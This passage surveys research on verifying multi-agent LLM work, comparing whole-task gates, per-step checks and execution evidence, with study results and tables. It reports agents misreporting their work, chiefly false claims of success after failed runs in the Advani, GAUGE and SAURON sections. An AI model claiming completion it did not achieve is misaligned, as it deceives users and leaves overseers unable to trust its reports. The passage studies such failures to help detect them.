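### What goes wrong in real teams

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of how teams fail. It collected 1,642 traces (records of runs) from seven open-source systems for coding, mathematics and general tasks. Six experts read 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, to build a list of failure types. Three annotators then labelled small batches independently and revised the definitions until they agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full set. Its labels matched the experts' 94% of the time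 (kappa 0.77).

The result is a list of fourteen kinds of failure in three categories:

| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), assuming instead of asking (6.8%) |
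| Task verification | 24% | Incorrect verification (9.1%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

A whole-task gate is meant to stop several of these failures. Cemri and colleagues found that many verifiers in these systems checked only superficial things, such as whether code compiled or still contained "to do" comments. One system, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. It produced a chess program that passed its reviews without being checked against the rules of chess. When asked for a word game "without having a fixed word bank", it delivered a game with a fixed list of words. Comparing the game with the request would have exposed the fault.

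The categories do not match the four routes in the shop example. A violated requirement counts as "disobeying the task specification" whether the lead dropped it from a brief or an agent read it and ignored it. The study therefore can't show how often requirements get lost in delegation. It also gives only modest support to the idea that bad verification causes failure. In ChatDev, incorrect verification occurred in 25% of unsuccessful examples and 20% of successful ones, and Cemri and colleagues describe verification flaws as often non-fatal.

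Cemri and colleagues then made a change to ChatDev that they describe in the main text as adding a check of the high-level task objective. ChatDev's success rate on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 40.6%, or from 8 tasks to 13. They report this gain as "+15.6%", which is in percentage points; the relative improvement is 62.5%. Five extra tasks out of 32 could partly be luck, and the results include no margin of error. On HumanEval, a standard set of short coding problems, the same change raised the score only from 89.6% to 91.5%. The model was most likely GPT-4o, which they name for a companion test that changed only the agents' prompts.

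The change resembled a gate in that it let work go back for revision. Before it, ChatDev's work moved through a fixed sequence of stages and then ended. Afterwards, the work ended only when the agent playing chief technology officer confirmed that the team had dealt with every review, or when it reached a maximum number of rounds. ChatDev's reviewer, tester and chief technology officer already had the customer's task in their prompts before the change, so the gain cannot come from showing the verifier the original request. It may come from the power to refuse completion, the extra rounds of work, or both.

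Another of their experiments is closer to a test of the gate. They rebuilt a system for solving mathematics problems so that only a verifier could end the discussion, and told it to distinguish values given in the original problem from values the other agents had assumed. With GPT-4o, accuracy on 200 problems rose from 84.25% to 88.83%. With the older GPT-4, it rose from 84.75% to 85.50%, which was not a statistically significant gain. A rewritten prompt that told the original agents to verify their answers did at least as well, reaching 89.00% with GPT-4o and 89.75% with GPT-4. A separate verifier therefore had no advantage over asking the agents to check themselves on these problems, but each problem was only a few sentences long, so the agents had little chance to lose track of requirements.

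The study's models all date from 2025 or earlier and are several generations behind those that teams use now. Its failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7% across systems and benchmarks, but they are weak evidence about current products. The kinds of failure may persist even if the rates change, because some depend on which agents see what information and which are allowed to end the work, and a better model does not change either.

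### A verifier that reads only the plan

A system can appear to have a whole-task gate when it does not. *Verified Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a market research system with five phases. A planner splits the user's question into sub-questions, assigns each to a specialised agent and writes criteria for a complete answer. The agents then work, in parallel where possible. A verifier scores each result for completeness, and a replanner orders retries or adds new sub-questions. A final step combines the results into an answer.

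In Zhang and colleagues' prompt outlines, the verifier receives one sub-question, the planner's criteria, the result and the results it depends on. The user's question goes to the planner, the replanner and the final step, but not to the verifier, although Zhang and colleagues write that the verifier judges whether the agents' collective results satisfy the original query. In the notation used here, the verifier computes v(tᵢ, oᵢ) for each part, and nothing computes V(T, O) once the final answer exists. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if the planner frames a sub-question badly, the verifier may accept a well-sourced but irrelevant answer.

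The system also doesn't fail closed, because it writes the final answer as soon as any one of five conditions holds. The conditions include having complete answers to 80% of the sub-questions, improving by less than 5% in a round, using a million tokens, and finishing three rounds. More than 75% of the test questions ended because of limits like the last three, and the system still wrote an answer.

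The test compared three set-ups on 25 questions from domain experts:

| Set-up | Completeness (1–5) | Source quality (1–5) | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the tools | 3.1 | 2.6 | 100,000 | 165 seconds |
| A fixed sequence of agents, no verification | 3.5 | 3.2 | 350,000 | 420 seconds |
| The full system | 4.2 | 4.1 | 850,000 | 900 seconds |

The full system clearly produced fuller answers, but the comparison doesn't show that verification was the reason. The full system also planned its own sub-questions, replanned when results were poor and used 8.5 times as many tokens as the single agent. Zhang and colleagues did not test these features separately. Claude Opus 4.5 was also both the verifier during the work and the judge that first scored the answers, so answers revised to meet its standard of completeness would tend to get high scores from it. Human experts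 reviewed the scores but changed fewer than 15% of them.

Zhang and colleagues' results are weak evidence against a whole-task gate, because a system built like theirs will mostly find the failures that a part check can find. Most of the replanner's actions were retries of incomplete sub-questions, and few were new sub-questions. They conclude that failed searches and faulty tools caused more gaps than poor planning did. If that is generally true, part checks would catch most problems. But their verifier checked only for gaps within the sub-questions. The replanner also received the user's question and could have detected that something was missing, but its main input was a list of incomplete parts, and its instructions required it to retry all of them.

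### A gate that can only read

Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, describe a system in which a working agent can only propose that a task is complete. A separate verifier with read-only access accepts the proposal only if eleven conditions hold. These include that the claim matches the current objective and success criteria, the evidence reaches a required minimum, the task has a clear owner, and no blocking problem remains open. If the evidence is weak or the check did not run, the system withholds completion. A blocked task goes to a named owner for repair and then has to pass the verifier again.

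Nguyen and Tran give a practical reason for the ban on editing. If the verifier quietly fixed faulty work and recorded a success, the log would not show whether the work had passed as submitted or the verifier had changed it.

Nguyen and Tran's gate differs from the algorithm above in what the verifier reads. The verifier compares the claim with a recorded objective and a list of success criteria, but Nguyen and Tran do not specify that these preserve the user's wording. If the coordinating agent writes them from its own understanding, the verifier will check the claim against any misreading they contain. The verifier also receives its evidence in a prepared packet, which must list what is missing as well as what is present. This rule is sensible, but it relies on whoever fills in the packet.

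In the published figures, 1,791 of the 1,800 verification events with a known outcome (99.5%) were successes. A success means the check ended in acceptance, so this rate doesn't measure how many of the accepted tasks were really finished. Nearly all of the events came from tests, drills and similar sessions, and 1,762 came from a single burst of activity. Only 17 came from production work. The verifier accepted nine of those and blocked eight. The records give only a generic reason for the blocks, so nobody can tell from them whether the verifier was right.

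Nguyen and Tran claim that a read-only gate with structured records lets people inspect decisions about completion and makes those decisions easier to withhold when evidence is weak. They do not claim that the gate raises the success rate or makes the system reliable in production, and they did not compare the system with an ungated version. They expect the overhead to outweigh the benefit on low-risk tasks. Their study is evidence that developers can build such a gate and audit its decisions, but whether it stops many false completions remains unknown.

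### The missing experiment

The case for the gate would be much stronger if an experiment had isolated the effect of reading the original task, but no published experiment of this kind is known. In such an experiment, the same verifier would check the same set of finished outputs, some with faults from each of the four routes, using the same evidence. Only the task description would change, with the verifier reading the user's request in one condition, the lead's summary in another, and the briefs in a third.

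*TeamBench* comes close in its design because it controls which agents can read the specification, but every verifier it tests has the full specification. When Kim and colleagues removed the verifier from teams with Gemini-3 Flash in all roles, the average partial score rose by 5.5 points. In a separate test with three models, verifiers approved 49.4% of the failing work on which they gave a verdict. Access to the original request is not enough to make a good verifier, although it may still be better than a summary.

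Some evidence suggests that a verifier can need more than the request. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that builds verifiers for agent tasks, including a component that supplies domain rules the task does not state. Removing that component lowered the verifier's agreement score from 0.787 to 0.472 on a benchmark of dialogue tasks but changed nothing on a benchmark of software repairs. For a shop, such unstated rules might include how long the law requires it to keep invoices. The gate should therefore pass along the user's words and add any standing rules that apply.

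The closest controlled experiment varied the evidence but kept the task the same. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) gave seven models more and less complete records of the same agent runs. One version hid the steps of delegated work, so the verifier saw only the instruction to a subagent and the result it returned. In that version, 30.9% of the verdicts that had been correct with the full record became wrong or disappeared. Across this and two other ways of hiding detail, restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts.

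A whole-task verifier with the user's exact words can therefore still fail if it sees the work only through the subagents' reports, so it needs to open the database, files and logs. In the tests, verifiers that gave a direct verdict more often gave a wrong one when the steps were hidden, while those that first had to assess the visible evidence more often declined to decide. If a gate requires evidence for every requirement and rejects work when that evidence is missing, a verifier that declines to decide causes a delay, while a wrong "accept" lets a false completion through.

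## The case for checking each part as it is made

A whole-task verifier starts only when the team has finished. Developers who prefer part checks argue that by then an error may be hard to find and undo. If nobody notices the shop's missing year of orders until then, the report page already shows sales totals based on incomplete data, and someone has to trace a wrong total back through the page, the copy and the schema. A part check is also easier, since it covers only one output. When it fails, the lead knows which subagent has to redo its work.

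### Errors that disappear into later work

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed errors through a chain of four agents that turned company filings into a financial report. A researcher extracted figures, an analyst computed ratios and yearly changes, a writer turned these into prose, and a reviewer checked the text for internal consistency. Only the researcher saw the filings. Singh and Pawar altered 346 of the researcher's figures, across 140 questions, before the analyst received them. In their Boeing example, the researcher's notes list costs of $71.2 billion instead of the correct $63.1 billion. The analyst then calculates an 8.3% rise, the writer attributes it to supply chain problems, and the reviewer approves the reasoning.

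A GPT-4o judge that could not see the filings flagged 72.0% of the altered figures in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the final report. For a program that compared the text with the correct figures, the rate fell from 91.9% to 67.1%. Part of this decline may simply be because some altered figures were dropped before the final report, leaving nothing to detect. In a later experiment without any checks, only 60.7% of the altered figures reached the final report.

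That later experiment compared three arrangements, using the same kind of program as the checker:

| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no altered figure | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The comparison is weaker evidence against a final gate than it looks, because the check at the end could detect an error but no agent remained to correct it, whereas a gate sends rejected work back for repair. The program also had the correct figures, which a real part verifier rarely has. The results still support checking an output before other agents build on it. The check after the researcher caught 75.4% of the altered figures, and all three checks together caught 76.9%.

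Quality fell because agents handled the corrections badly. In 87 of 266 interventions, the next agent removed the incorrect figure without inserting the correct one, which left a gap in the report. Checking each part therefore needs to include a repair step, and someone needs to check the repair too.

### Checks that the planner writes in advance

Singh and Pawar's program had reference figures to compare with, but for most tasks someone has to work out what a good part looks like. In VeriMAP, the system described in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, the planning agent does this when it splits the task. It names every input and output, specifies its format, and writes checks for each subtask. Each check is a short Python program if code can decide the matter, or a plain-language instruction for a model to apply if it can't.

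The planner has read the whole task, so it can build the relevant details into these small checks. The verifier then only has to run them, without reasoning about the overall task. For the shop's data copy, the planner could write a program that counts the orders for each year in both databases and fails if any count differs.

A subtask passes only if all its checks pass. If one fails, the agent tries again with the error message or the verifier's explanation, up to three times by default. If it still fails, the planner writes a new plan based on the record of what went wrong, and the work restarts from the beginning. By default, the system stops after five rounds.

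The main test used GPT-4.1 as the planner and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini for the subtasks. It compared VeriMAP with a single GPT-4.1 agent, a team without verification, and a team whose verifier simply asked whether each output satisfied its brief. The scores are percentages of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Team, no verifier | Team, generic verifier | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions about news articles) | 68.4 | 67.0 | 77.6 | 78.2 |
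| HumanEval (short programs) | 90.2 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 93.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (realistic programs) | 36.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 40.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.8 | 57.2 | 87.0 | 93.6 |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 40.8 | 21.4 | 29.0 | 41.2 |

VeriMAP came first on every benchmark, but its lead over the single agent ranged from 9.8 points on the news questions to 0.4 on competition mathematics. Its 4.1-point lead on BigCodeBench-Hard amounts to three of 74 tasks. The comparison with the generic verifier is better evidence about the checks themselves. VeriMAP led it by about 12 points on each of the two hardest benchmarks and by almost nothing on the news questions, where nearly all its checks were in plain language.

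The error rates help to explain this. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the generic verifier wrongly accepted 71.6% of tasks, the same share that its team got wrong. It seems to have approved every faulty program, so a failed check never prompted a new plan. VeriMAP wrongly accepted 23.0% and wrongly rejected 21.6%. On competition mathematics, however, VeriMAP's checks wrongly accepted 55.4%. Writing a check for one step of a hard proof can be nearly as difficult as writing the step itself.

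Results with other planners were less consistent. With OpenAI's o3 as planner, VeriMAP solved 68.4% of the competition problems, compared with 58.6% for o3 alone. With Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, it answered 64.6% of the news questions correctly, compared with 79.0% for the team with the generic verifier and 84.4% for Claude alone. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the pattern still suggests that checks written by the planner are most useful when a program can test whether a part is right.

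### A million steps without an error

Splitting a task very finely can make each check almost trivial. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the test allowed no mistakes.

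MAKER gave each move to a separate agent and used votes in place of a verifier. Several copies of GPT-4.1 mini answered the same step until one answer led every other by three votes. The system also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because in early tests agents whose reasoning had gone wrong tended to produce them.

Let p be the probability that a single answer is right, and k the required lead. In the worst case, all wrong answers agree with one another. The vote then selects the right move with probability

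1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and the probability of completing s steps without error is this number raised to the power s. If each answer is right 99.9% of the time, a system without voting has practically no chance of finishing a million steps. With a required lead of three votes, its chance is about 99.9%. If each answer is right only 99% of the time, a lead of three gives a chance of about 34%, and a lead of four raises it to about 99%. Since the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, reliability stays affordable.

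In the actual run, MAKER made no errors. One step needed 18 rounds of voting, which suggests that agents can share a tendency to get a particular step wrong. Discarding suspicious answers reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

The task made this split unusually safe. Meyerson and colleagues gave every agent the winning strategy and defined a step in advance. Each agent needed only that strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and it passed the complete new position to the next agent, so no requirement could get lost between steps. All the steps were alike, and each had one right answer under the strategy, so a program could compare votes exactly.

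But the shop's five-minute limit on downtime applies to all the steps together, so even a unanimous vote on each step would not ensure that the limit is met. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested only how well agents carry out a known plan. They leave the automatic discovery of good ways to split a task to future work, apart from promising early trials on multiplying large numbers.

### Which steps to check, and when

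MAKER's steps were so small that repeating them cost little, but verifying larger steps can be expensive. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that adding a verifier to a single output increased its cost by up to 53.2 times and its delay by up to 28.9 times, so they looked for the steps where verification matters most.

Researchers planted faults in more than 100 workflows that a planning model had generated. Some faults changed a step's instructions, some removed context from earlier steps, and some replaced the step's output with a wrong one. They measured a step's vulnerability as the average loss of accuracy in the final result when that step was faulty. The final step was the most vulnerable, because no later agent could correct it. The first step was the second most vulnerable, since a misunderstanding there can affect everything after it. Among the steps in between, those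 that combined many inputs were the most vulnerable. The number of later steps that used a step's output made little difference.

Their system, Sherlock, uses a limited checking budget in that order and learns which type of verifier suits each step. It raised accuracy by 18.3% on average over the same workflows without verification. With the verifiers held constant, its choice of steps also beat random and evenly spaced choices. Singh and Pawar found that their last check added almost nothing, but the results may differ because they planted every error at the start of the chain, while Ro and colleagues planted faults at every position. In an agent team, the lead usually combines the parts in the final step, so there is reason to check the combined output even when each part has been checked.

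Sherlock saves time by letting later steps begin while a verifier is still working. If the verifier changes the output in a way that matters, the system discards the work that depended on it and resumes from the corrected version. Starting early reduced the time to a fully verified result by up to 48.7% on average on one benchmark.

A team that keeps working without such a restart can run into another problem, because a late correction may address an error that no longer exists. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studies this with a mathematical model of agents that revise their estimates in rounds. In its simplest form, the error e changes by the rule

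eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − α·eₜ₋δ

where α is the strength of the correction and δ is how many rounds old the verifier's information is. Suppose an estimate starts 10 too high and α is 0.5. With up-to-date information, the error shrinks to 5, then 2.5, and so on. With information five rounds old, the estimate is exactly right after two rounds, but the verifier is still responding to the original error and keeps lowering it. After six rounds, the estimate is 20 too low.

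The swings die out only if α is below 2·sin(π/(4δ + 2)). This limit is 1 for a delay δ of one round, about 0.62 for two and about 0.28 for five, so later corrections have to be weaker.

Evidence that real agents behave this way is limited. Itkin tested six language models on eight numerical questions and told the agents to follow corrections that a program calculated by this rule. In an exploratory analysis, five of the six models gave estimates that varied more when the delay was longer. This shows that agents can pass on a delayed correction, but not that ordinary verifiers correct by such a rule. A separate test of 400 factual questions could not establish whether delay made errors fluctuate more or less, largely because agents often declined to answer. Itkin narrowed the paper's claims accordingly in September 2026, three months after the first version.

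The model gives a reason not to correct work that has changed since the verifier saw it. It is a weaker argument against a final gate, because the output doesn't change during the check. Sherlock's restarts should also avoid the problem, because the correction applies to the version the verifier examined.

### The arithmetic of parts and splits

Checking each part can make it much more likely that all the parts are right. Suppose a task has ten parts, and each independently has a 0.95 probability of being right. The probability that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If part checks lead to the repair of 80% of errors, the probability that each part is wrong falls from 0.05 to 0.01, and the probability that all ten are right rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

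The parts can all be right and the result still wrong if the briefs do not add up to the user's request. Let f be the probability that the split is faithful to the task, n the number of parts, p the probability that a part is right before any check, and r the share of errors that the checks repair. Then:

P(success) = f × [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ

| | Split certainly faithful (f = 1) | Split faithful with probability 0.8 |
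|---|---|---|
| No part checks | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Checks repair 80% of errors | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Checks repair every error | 1.00 | 0.80 |

With f = 0.8, good part checks raise the chance of success from 0.48 to 0.72. Perfect checks would raise it only to 0.8, the most that any part check can achieve. Raising f to 0.9 while the checks still repair 80% of errors would give 0.81, slightly more than perfect checks would give at f = 0.8. With 100 parts and the same checks, the probability that all the parts are right falls to 0.37 even if the split is faithful. Checks therefore have to become stricter as the number of parts grows, which MAKER achieves by requiring a larger lead in the vote.

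The formula assumes that parts fail independently of one another and of the quality of the split. It also assumes that the checks fix every kind of error equally often and never spoil good work, and that the lead adds no faults when combining correct parts. It counts every unfaithful split as a failure, although a lead sometimes notices and fixes a bad split.

Agents often depend on one another in ways that the plan does not show. *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?* (Yao, Song and colleagues, 2025) examines the assumption that, once a subagent has the outputs its subtask builds on, the other subtasks do not affect its answer, and finds that this often fails during execution. The agents have no correct answers to compare their work with, so they can make inconsistent choices without noticing. The shop's mix-up of cents and euros could arise this way if the plan treated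 the data copy and the page as separate jobs.

Yao and colleagues' remedy, SeqCV, runs the subtasks one after another and gives each agent all the verified answers so far. It checks short stretches of text as an agent writes them and keeps only what several different models consistently support. When the models disagree, it discards the text and splits the subtask further. Yao and colleagues report accuracy up to 30% higher than that of existing agent systems. They also report that SeqCV gets more useful work done in a given time than parallel teams, because it avoids correcting the same inconsistency repeatedly.

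Failures can also coincide because agents share a model. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested pairs of agents in which one handed its work to the other, over 18,000 runs in total. When both agents used the same model, they failed together in 90.0% of the runs in which either failed. Some of this could come from the first agent passing on bad work, but giving the second agent a different model weakened the link significantly. Choosing that model from another company made no significant further difference.

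Shared failures can make the calculated chance of success either too low or too high. If errors in the ten parts tend to occur in the same runs, more of the other runs are free of errors, so 0.60 is too low. Without any assumption about how the failures are related, the probability that all ten parts are right could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95. But when a worker and its verifier share weaknesses, a calculation that treats their failures as independent gives too high a probability. Bhardwaj and colleagues make this point about any backup that fails along with the component it backs up. If a verifier from the same model leads to the repair of only 20% of errors instead of 80%, the chance that all ten parts are right is 0.66, hardly better than the 0.60 with no checks.

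### A verifier for each level of the plan

The main objection to checking each part is still that the checks inherit the planner's mistakes, which is why f caps the result. The VeriMAP paper acknowledges that a weaker planner would produce worse splits and worse checks.

One reply is to keep the part checks and add others above them. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, borrow the V-model from software engineering, which pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing. Their proposed system has three levels of specification, each with its own verifier:

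| What the verifier reads | What it checks | In the shop's case | What happens after a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step's instructions | Whether the step's output is what the instructions asked for | The copied records against the data-copy brief | An agent repeats the step |
| The split into subtasks | Whether the assembled parts fit together as the plan assumed | Whether the copied totals and the page use the same unit | The planner revises the split and discards only the work that depended on the fault |
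| The user's request | Whether the final result satisfies it | The running order system against the shop's own words | The system returns to the request or stops without an answer |

Ordinary program code enforces the verdicts, so an agent cannot ignore them. Each level allows a fixed number of rejections. If a level reaches its limit, the system stops and reports which level failed. At every level, code first runs checks that take little compute, and a judge examines only work that passes them.

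An example from Afoud and Wu's pilot shows why the middle level matters. The task was to name the son of the Italian navigator who had explored, for England, the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The answer is Sebastian Cabot. The agent correctly found that Esparza was born in Guadalajara, Mexico. The next subtask, to find a navigator connected with that region, returned the wrong person. The one after that was to find who had explored the east coast of "the region" in the previous result, although that result was a person. It returned James Cook, and the final subtask never produced an answer. Every completed step had passed its own check. Simply comparing the type of result one subtask produced with the type the next one needed would have exposed the faulty plan.

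In this reply, the top verifier does the whole-task check that supporters of a gate want. A developer who adopts all three levels disagrees with them only about how much checking should come before the gate.

The pilot covered much less than the full design. It had verifiers only for single steps and final answers, and included 47 runs on five questions with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Without verification, none of 20 runs produced an answer, because the agents kept calling tools until they reached a limit. With verification and no planner, eight of ten runs were correct and the other two stopped without answering. Checks written in code accounted for eight of the pilot's nine corrections. But the verified versions also stopped agents from repeating the same action, which alone might explain why the runs ended properly.

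Adding a planner made the results worse. Only one of the 12 runs that followed a plan was correct, compared with 12 of the 15 verified runs without one. Afoud and Wu suggest that planning may become useful again once a verifier checks how the parts fit together, but they have not yet built that verifier. The pilot also did not really test whether the top verifier can catch false completion, because no run produced a wrong final answer.

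## The case for relying on execution evidence

A verifier at any level of the plan still has to find out what the agents did. Supporters of execution evidence think verifiers fail mainly because they lack this information, and less often because they lack the text of the task. For example, a verifier who rereads the shop's request will not learn from it that a year of orders is missing from the new database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether language models could recognise false successes by reading records of agents' work, and found that the models did little better than guessing.

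### Counting false successes

Advani used runs from two public benchmarks. In tau2-bench, an agent handles customer service for an airline, a shop or a telecoms company, and another model plays the customer. Afterwards, a program compares the final state of the company's database with the state the task requires. Of 9,876 runs by eight models, 1,730 failed.

Advani sorted the failed runs by searching each agent's last message for set phrases. A run counted as a false success if the message contained a claim of completion ("successfully", "all set") and no admission of failure or hand-off to a human. It counted as an honest failure if the message contained an admission or hand-off and no claim of completion, and as ambiguous otherwise. Human labels matched the program's in 91.5% of 200 unambiguous cases.

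| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Shop | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecoms | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

False successes occurred in 616 runs, about 6% of the total. Their share of a model's failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

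In the other benchmark, AppWorld, agents do personal errands through apps for email, payments and shopping. They end by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Advani kept only the two agent designs that sometimes wrote "fail", because the others claimed success whenever they finished. The agents claimed success in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status. They claimed success 2,014 times in all, so about 71% of those claims were false. The models were GPT-4o and others of its generation or older, so the rate is weak evidence about current agents.

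### What five judges made of the transcripts

Advani then showed five judges about 200 tau2-bench runs, roughly half of them false successes and half true ones. Each judge stated whether the agent had completed the task and how confident it was. Advani turned the answer into a failure score, s, between 0 and 1, and measured how well the scores separated the two groups with a statistic called AUROC:

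AUROC = P(s_false > s_true) + ½ · P(s_false = s_true)

Here s_false is the score of a randomly chosen false success and s_true is the score of a randomly chosen true success. A perfect judge gets 1 and a judge that guesses gets 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the judge tends to rank the runs in the wrong order.

| What the judge received | GPT-4o | Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
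| Full transcript | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| Transcript without the agent's closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Transcript and a five-point checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| Only the user's requests, tool calls and results | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Transcript, with an instruction to go turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
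| Transcript and the full task specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | not tested | not tested |

No judge scored above 0.65 under any prompt. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.632 with the specification and at best 0.640 without it, and Advani concludes that judges have the information they need but fail to use it. But the 0.640 came from a prompt that left out the agent's closing message, and according to the paper's appendix, the judges with the specification saw that message. The right baseline is therefore the full transcript, on which Sonnet scored 0.576. Against that baseline, the specification raised Sonnet's score by 0.056 and GPT-4o's by 0.041, and left Llama's almost unchanged. Removing the closing message raised Sonnet's score by 0.064, but Advani did not test removing it and adding the specification together. With about 100 runs in each group, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.04,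 so any of these differences could be chance.

The specification may therefore have helped a little, but it was far from enough. This was so even though it listed the actions the agent should have taken, which a judge could have compared with the tool calls. Judges without the specification could still read the customer's requests in the transcript, as a whole-task verifier would.

Confident language seems to be part of the reason. Three of the judges gave lower failure scores, by 0.27 to 0.36, to messages that claimed completion than to messages that admitted failure, whatever the actual outcome. People can make the same mistake. *GAUGE* (2026) describes a run in which a customer asked an agent to change all pending T-shirt orders. The agent made 12 of 13 tool calls correctly and reported that the changes were complete, but it left one order unchanged. A human panel rated the interaction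 5.5 out of 7.

The transcript may also not show whether a run succeeded. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports similarly poor performance by a judge, with an AUROC of 0.433, on an earlier version of the benchmark. Success on that benchmark depends on the final state of the database, and some tasks require no change to it, so a successful run and a failed one can end with the same polite hand-off.

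On AppWorld, the judges received only the sequence of calls the agent had made, with or without the task. The score compared their judgments of false successes and honest failures. Both are failures, so a perfect judge that was equally sure of each would score 0.5. Adding the task lowered Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.368 to 0.289, which means that Sonnet judged the honest failures to look even more like failures than the false successes did. The drop does not show that Sonnet became worse at telling failed work from finished work, or that a verifier should not see the original request.

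### Simple detectors and a customer who can check

Advani also trained simple classifiers on how often words and two-word phrases appeared in the tau2-bench transcripts. On tasks they had not seen in training, one reached an AUROC of 0.83. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, against 13% for the best judge. But half of its flags were false alarms, and a classifier trained on airline conversations did much worse on shop conversations, and vice versa (AUROC of about 0.67 to 0.70). Such a detector could be used to pick out work for closer review, but not to determine whether to accept it.

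The corresponding AppWorld score of 0.95 is of limited use for judging whether an agent's report of success is true, because the data contained only failed runs. The detector learned to distinguish failures the agent had reported as successes from other failures, and a harness can already do that by reading the agent's report.

The telecoms results are more promising. In that domain, the simulated customer could check the state independently of the agent, and only 15 of 442 failures were false successes. Agents may claim less when someone can contradict them, or the customer may notice the failure before the conversation ends. But telecoms tasks differ from the rest in other ways, and Advani had only one domain of this kind, so the paper presents the effect of independent checking as a hypothesis.

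### Giving the judge access to the work

Newer models have replaced all five of Advani's judges, so their scores are not conclusive on their own. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *AJ-Bench*, where the same model judged the same work with and without tools for checking it. The test covered 516 agent runs on 155 tasks. With the tools, the judge could search the web, query the files or database, or operate the software the agent had used. The results are F1 scores from 0 to 100, which combine the share of the judge's positive verdicts that were right with the share of actual positives it found.

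With access to execution evidence, GPT-5 mini's score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The stronger Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without that access, so a better model can make up for some missing evidence. Allowing more steps in the environment helped reliably, but longer reasoning did not.

In a follow-up with two models, Sheshanarayana and Goli similarly found that showing judges the complete record recovered many more lost verdicts than asking them again. The judges had lost these verdicts when part of the record was hidden. Asking again with the same partial record recovered 22.5% to 33.1% of them. Adding the names of the hidden actions, but not their contents, recovered 34.0% to 53.9%. The complete record recovered 73.6% to 82.5%.

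Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, provide evidence from a recent model. Claude Opus 4.8 worked as a personal assistant in 100 simulated episodes, and people judged whether it had met 2,586 requirements. Several verifiers, all using GPT-5.6 Sol, then tried to find the requirements it had failed:

| Verifier | Final state | Record of actions | F1 (0–1) |
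|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | No | No | 0.65 |
| Archipelago | Yes | No | 0.92 |
| Gandalf | Yes | No | 0.92 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Yes | Yes | 0.52 |
| SAURON | Yes | Yes | 0.96 |

The verifiers differ in more than their access to evidence, and Agent-as-a-Judge's low score shows that access alone is not enough. A judge can look in the wrong place or draw a conclusion that its evidence does not support. In SAURON, Sanayei and colleagues' own system, one model proposes a claim and points to the evidence for it. A program or a second model then retrieves that evidence and checks the claim before it can count towards a verdict. In one episode, the assistant said it had updated a spending report. SAURON found that the report listed Amazon purchases as $1,147, while the account data the assistant had retrieved showed $1,832.48.

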